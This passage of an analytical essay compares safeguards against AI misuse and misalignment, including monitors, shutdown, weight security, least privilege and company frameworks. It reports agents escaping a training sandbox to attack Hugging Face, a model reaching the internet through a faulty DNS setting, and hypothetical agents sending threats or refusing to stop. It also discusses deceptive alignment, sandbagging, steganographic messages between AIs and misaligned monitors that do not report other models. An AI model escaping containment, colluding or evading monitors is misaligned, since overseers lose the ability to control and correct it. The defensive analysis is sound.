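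Gating works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals with a little more training. Developers therefore limit which employees can access the weights and for how long. They can also run the model inside hardware enclaves, parts of a chip that keep data encrypted whenever it leaves the processor. Protecting the weights is one of the few safeguards that fit both of DeepMind's plans almost unchanged, since it hinders thieves as well as a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.

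It does nothing for models whose weights are public. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) noted that some developers, such as Mistral, deliberately release models without safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from open-weight models.

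Shah and colleagues also warn that their misuse plan assumes a dangerous capability will sit inside one advanced model guarded by one developer. The capability might instead come from several components working together, each easy to rebuild. A safeguard on one component would then achieve little, because a bad actor could rebuild that component without the safeguard.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes a related problem with the skills that people add to agents. It treats a skill as a set of capabilities and counts every ordered arrangement of one or more of them as something the skill makes possible. Suppose one skill can read the shop's customer list and write a file, and another can send email. The first allows four arrangements (each capability alone, and the two in either order) and the second allows one. An agent with both skills has three capabilities, which allow 15 arrangements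 (3 single capabilities, 6 ordered pairs and 6 ordered triples). Someone who vets the skills one at a time examines only five of these, and misses the one in which the agent reads the customer list and emails it to a stranger.

*Runaway Reaction* proves that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but safe skills can form an unsafe combination. This is close to common sense, and it doesn't show how many of the extra arrangements are harmful. But it does show that the check has to cover the whole combination, which whoever runs the agent can test, as the shop owner could.

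DeepMind's problem is worse because the attacker assembles the system and won't test it for anyone else's benefit. The GTG-1002 operators still depended on Claude, so Anthropic could cut them off. If they could have switched to a public model of similar ability, refusals, classifiers and bans would all have failed. The only protection left would have been at the point where the agent's actions reach people.

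### Limiting actions and dealing with the aftermath

Under the rule of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access a task needs. Shah and colleagues think the rule can go further with AI agents than with people, because an agent's job is usually narrower. A programming agent might need only to read the internet and write to a short list of sites, but a human programmer couldn't work that way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds sandboxes, passwords with limited scope and "rollback hooks" that can undo a step. Rollback would help with a deleted database if there is a backup, but not with a threat that the rival has already read.

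These limits protect other people only if someone other than a malicious owner sets them. In A and D the owner wants the reviews posted, so he will grant any access needed to post them.

A monitor can examine each action before it happens. When one looks suspicious, the system can send it for an audit, substitute an action from a more trusted model, or ask the same agent to try several more times and use the least suspicious result. The repeated attempts also provide evidence about the agent. If one of its ten draft emails to the rival contains a threat, the system can send another draft, but if all ten do, somebody should look closely at the agent.

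Shutdown is the last resort, and it isn't always safe. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where something still has to steer after the agent is stopped. An agent that expects to be shut down also has a reason to make people depend on it, so they suggest regular drills with the fallback system. For the shop, a drill might mean taking orders by hand for a day.

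Possible targets can also protect themselves. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to find and fix weaknesses in power companies and other essential services before attackers can exploit them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made such resilience a separate priority because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention isn't enough. For the rival, resilience could mean a review site that accepts reviews only from real customers, or a payment company that calls the account holder before freezing an account. These measures don't depend on who supplied the goal or which model the agent runs, but the burden falls on the targets, who didn't create the danger.

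*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) gives responders a scale for loss of control, from level 0 (nothing unusual) to level 5 (control has broken down and corrective measures don't work). Its seven indicators for placing a case on the scale include deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The scale is most helpful when incidents accumulate and less clear about single cases. Isolated incidents in real use belong at level 2. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear whether one of these is enough, so variant D could be at level 2 or level 4. The indicators also don't separate disobedience from obedience very well. Posting fake reviews counts as deception because it produces false beliefs in people, even though the owner has complete control in variant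 A.

### The safeguards applied to the shop

The table assumes that the owner rents the model from a developer, which can see what the agent does.

| Safeguard and part | A: smear ordered | B: unrequested threat | C: "never back down" | D: won't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans (person) | Checks fail if his record is clean; a ban works until he changes supplier | Fail, since he means no harm | Fail, for the same reason as in B | As in A; a ban may also cut off the agent |
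| Refusals and request filters (goal) | Work if the model recognises the order and he can't talk it round | Fail, since the request is harmless | Mostly fail, since the phrase is harmless by itself | Can stop the reviews; too late after that |
| Alignment training and limits on means (plan) | Work only if the limits bind the owner too | Work best here | Work if the limits outrank the phrase | Could prevent the frozen account and make the agent stop |
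| Weight security (capability) | Keeps him from stripping out refusals | No effect | No effect | Matters only if the agent tries to copy itself |
| Tool permissions and sandboxes (action) | Fail if he sets them | Work if emails to new contacts need approval | Fail if he approves without reading | Work if the agent can't reach the payment company or the staff |
| Monitoring (action) | The developer's can work; his own is useless | Works if it checks before sending | His own fails, since he doesn't read it; the developer's can work | Limits the damage |
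| Shutdown (aftermath) | He won't use it; the developer can | Too late for the first email | Later still, since nobody is watching | His order fails; cutting off access works |
| Resilient targets (aftermath) | Work if the site checks reviewers | Help if the rival knows where to report a threat | As in B | Work against the reviews and the freeze, less against threats |

No single safeguard in the table covers all four columns. Monitoring by the developer comes closest, if the developer acts on what it finds. The developer would also have to read much of its customers' business correspondence, including that of the many customers who do nothing wrong.

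### Ngo's pairs of techniques

Ngo argues for dropping the distinction partly because he thinks the technical work is much the same. He pairs watching users with watching AIs, since both need similar infrastructure. He pairs finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody planted in a model, with finding deceptive alignment, because in both cases some inputs make a model suddenly behave in a completely different way. He also pairs jailbreaks with steganography, in which AIs hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. In both, an input leads an AI to do something bad, and the main difference is whether a person or another AI wrote it.

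The same detection methods can work for both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, and these actions would look much the same whether a customer ordered them or the system took them on its own.

Monitoring can detect both misuse and misalignment, but misalignment may be harder to deal with once detected. If monitoring catches a customer misusing the system, the developer can ban that customer without affecting others. If it catches a misaligned model, every copy may have the same fault, and the developer may have to withdraw a product that many people rely on. Misalignment may also make the monitor itself unreliable. Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report another model. A criminal customer can try to fool the monitor,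 but the monitor has no reason to help him.

The standard defence against jailbreaks is to train the model on the ones the developer finds. But Shah and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor's alarms to train a model that misbehaves on its own, since the model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

Someone has to plant a backdoor, so the developer can guard against it by vetting staff and checking who changed the training data. Neither precaution would prevent deceptive alignment, which can arise without anyone planting it. The triggers may differ too. A saboteur can choose a phrase so odd that no tester would type it. A deceptively aligned model would presumably wait for an opportunity to pursue its own goals. Testers can try to stage one, though the model may recognise the test.

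A model targeted by a jailbreak is usually unwilling, so it makes sense to train it to resist. When one AI sends another a hidden message, both may be willing, in which case the developer has to break the connection between them, for instance by rewording messages in transit. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's "GO" set off another, much as a jailbreak might, but it was posted openly on a message board. Isolating the agents properly would have prevented this, while a better jailbreak filter might not have flagged the word "GO".

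### How company frameworks separate the two risks

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts risks mainly by capability, with three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can often apply it without deciding whose goal a model is pursuing, because a model that can hack a bank is dangerous whether a user tells it to or it does so on its own initiative.

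OpenAI has a separate list of research categories, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, all of which would make a misaligned model harder to catch or contain. In 2025 OpenAI was still developing tests for these, so its firmest commitments covered the abilities that attackers would most want.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. The Critical requirement matters more for misalignment because a model in development has no customers, so the main dangers are thieves, insiders and the model itself. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so screening customers would not have prevented it.

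OpenAI later published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The risks it covers include cyber offence, weapons risks, harmful manipulation and, as a separate category, loss of control. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI could in principle classify the same incident in two ways.

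Google DeepMind treats the two risks more separately. Shah and colleagues carry out their misuse plan through Google's Frontier Safety Framework, under which Google tests models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards when it finds them. Their misalignment plan starts with good oversight during training, regardless of the capability test results. However, the framework has also included an approach to deceptive alignment since February 2025, so it isn't only about misuse.

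The AI Safety Level 3 protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 mostly addressed misuse. They made its model's weights harder to steal and aimed to limit its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Preventing the break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests would have required a different safeguard because, as in OpenAI's case, no outsider had asked for the attacks. A test network with no route to real companies would have prevented them even if the models had misunderstood everything they were told.

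### What OpenAI changed after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and tightened security on its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it strengthened isolation for untrusted code, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The July agents had used such a service as their message board.

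OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

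The rule about pausing may be the most important change. Staff had seen warning signs before the July attack, and better detectors wouldn't have helped much if people still carried on when unsure.

By November, OpenAI had stopped giving models live internet access during training. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape from the sandbox and contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them.

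The evidence that monitoring works comes from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for and the recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitors.

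A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training used a faulty DNS setting to get limited internet access. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't made its own off switch.

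These measures act on what the agents do and on the aftermath, and OpenAI now also asks for stronger evidence of alignment during training. All of this fits OpenAI's description of the July attack as misaligned behaviour. If it had classed the attack as misuse, it might reasonably have spent the money on screening customers instead. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023.

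### Six incidents in a thousand agents

An example with invented numbers helps show the harm a wrong label can do. A company hosts 1,000 agents. Five have malicious operators, and each of these agents has a 40 per cent chance of causing a harmful incident in a year, so the expected total is 2 incidents. The other 995 have benign operators and a 0.4 per cent chance each, which adds about 4 more. The company can afford only one of two measures. Screening would stop 80 per cent of the malicious operators, while better training and tighter permissions would halve the use of unsanctioned means by agents with benign operators.

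| Measure | Incidents from malicious operators | Incidents from benign operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Screening | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Halving unsanctioned means | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Screening removes 1.6 incidents and the other measure removes about 2, although a malicious operator is 100 times as likely to cause one.

Now suppose that the company calls all six incidents misuse because a person set up every agent. It will expect screening to remove 80 per cent of them, or 4.8 incidents, and leave 1.2, but 4.4 will remain. The company may well conclude that its screening is too lax and tighten it, but even perfect screening would leave the 4 incidents caused by honest operators' agents. If tighter screening wrongly rejected 2 per cent of honest operators, it would turn away about 20 businesses to stop four or five criminals.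 The company might also ban the four honest operators, and then host the same model for the people who replace them.

Calling all six incidents misalignment is also a mistake. The company would expect to halve the total to 3 but would end up with 4, including both incidents that somebody intended.

The better choice depends on the mix of operators and on how serious the incidents are. With these rates, screening prevents more incidents than the other measure once at least seven in 1,000 operators are malicious. People who intend harm probably do more of it, and if each malicious incident were ten times as serious as a benign one, screening would prevent the equivalent of 16 benign incidents, while the other measure would prevent 2. But some operators the company turns away will go to a competitor, so screening benefits the public less than the company's own figures suggest.

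To make this choice, the company needs to know how many of its incidents were like A and how many like B. Cases like C are the easiest to miscount. The owner is partly to blame, so an investigator may classify his case as misuse. But an identity check would not have prevented the incident, while an agent that paused itself whenever nobody had read its logs for a week might have.
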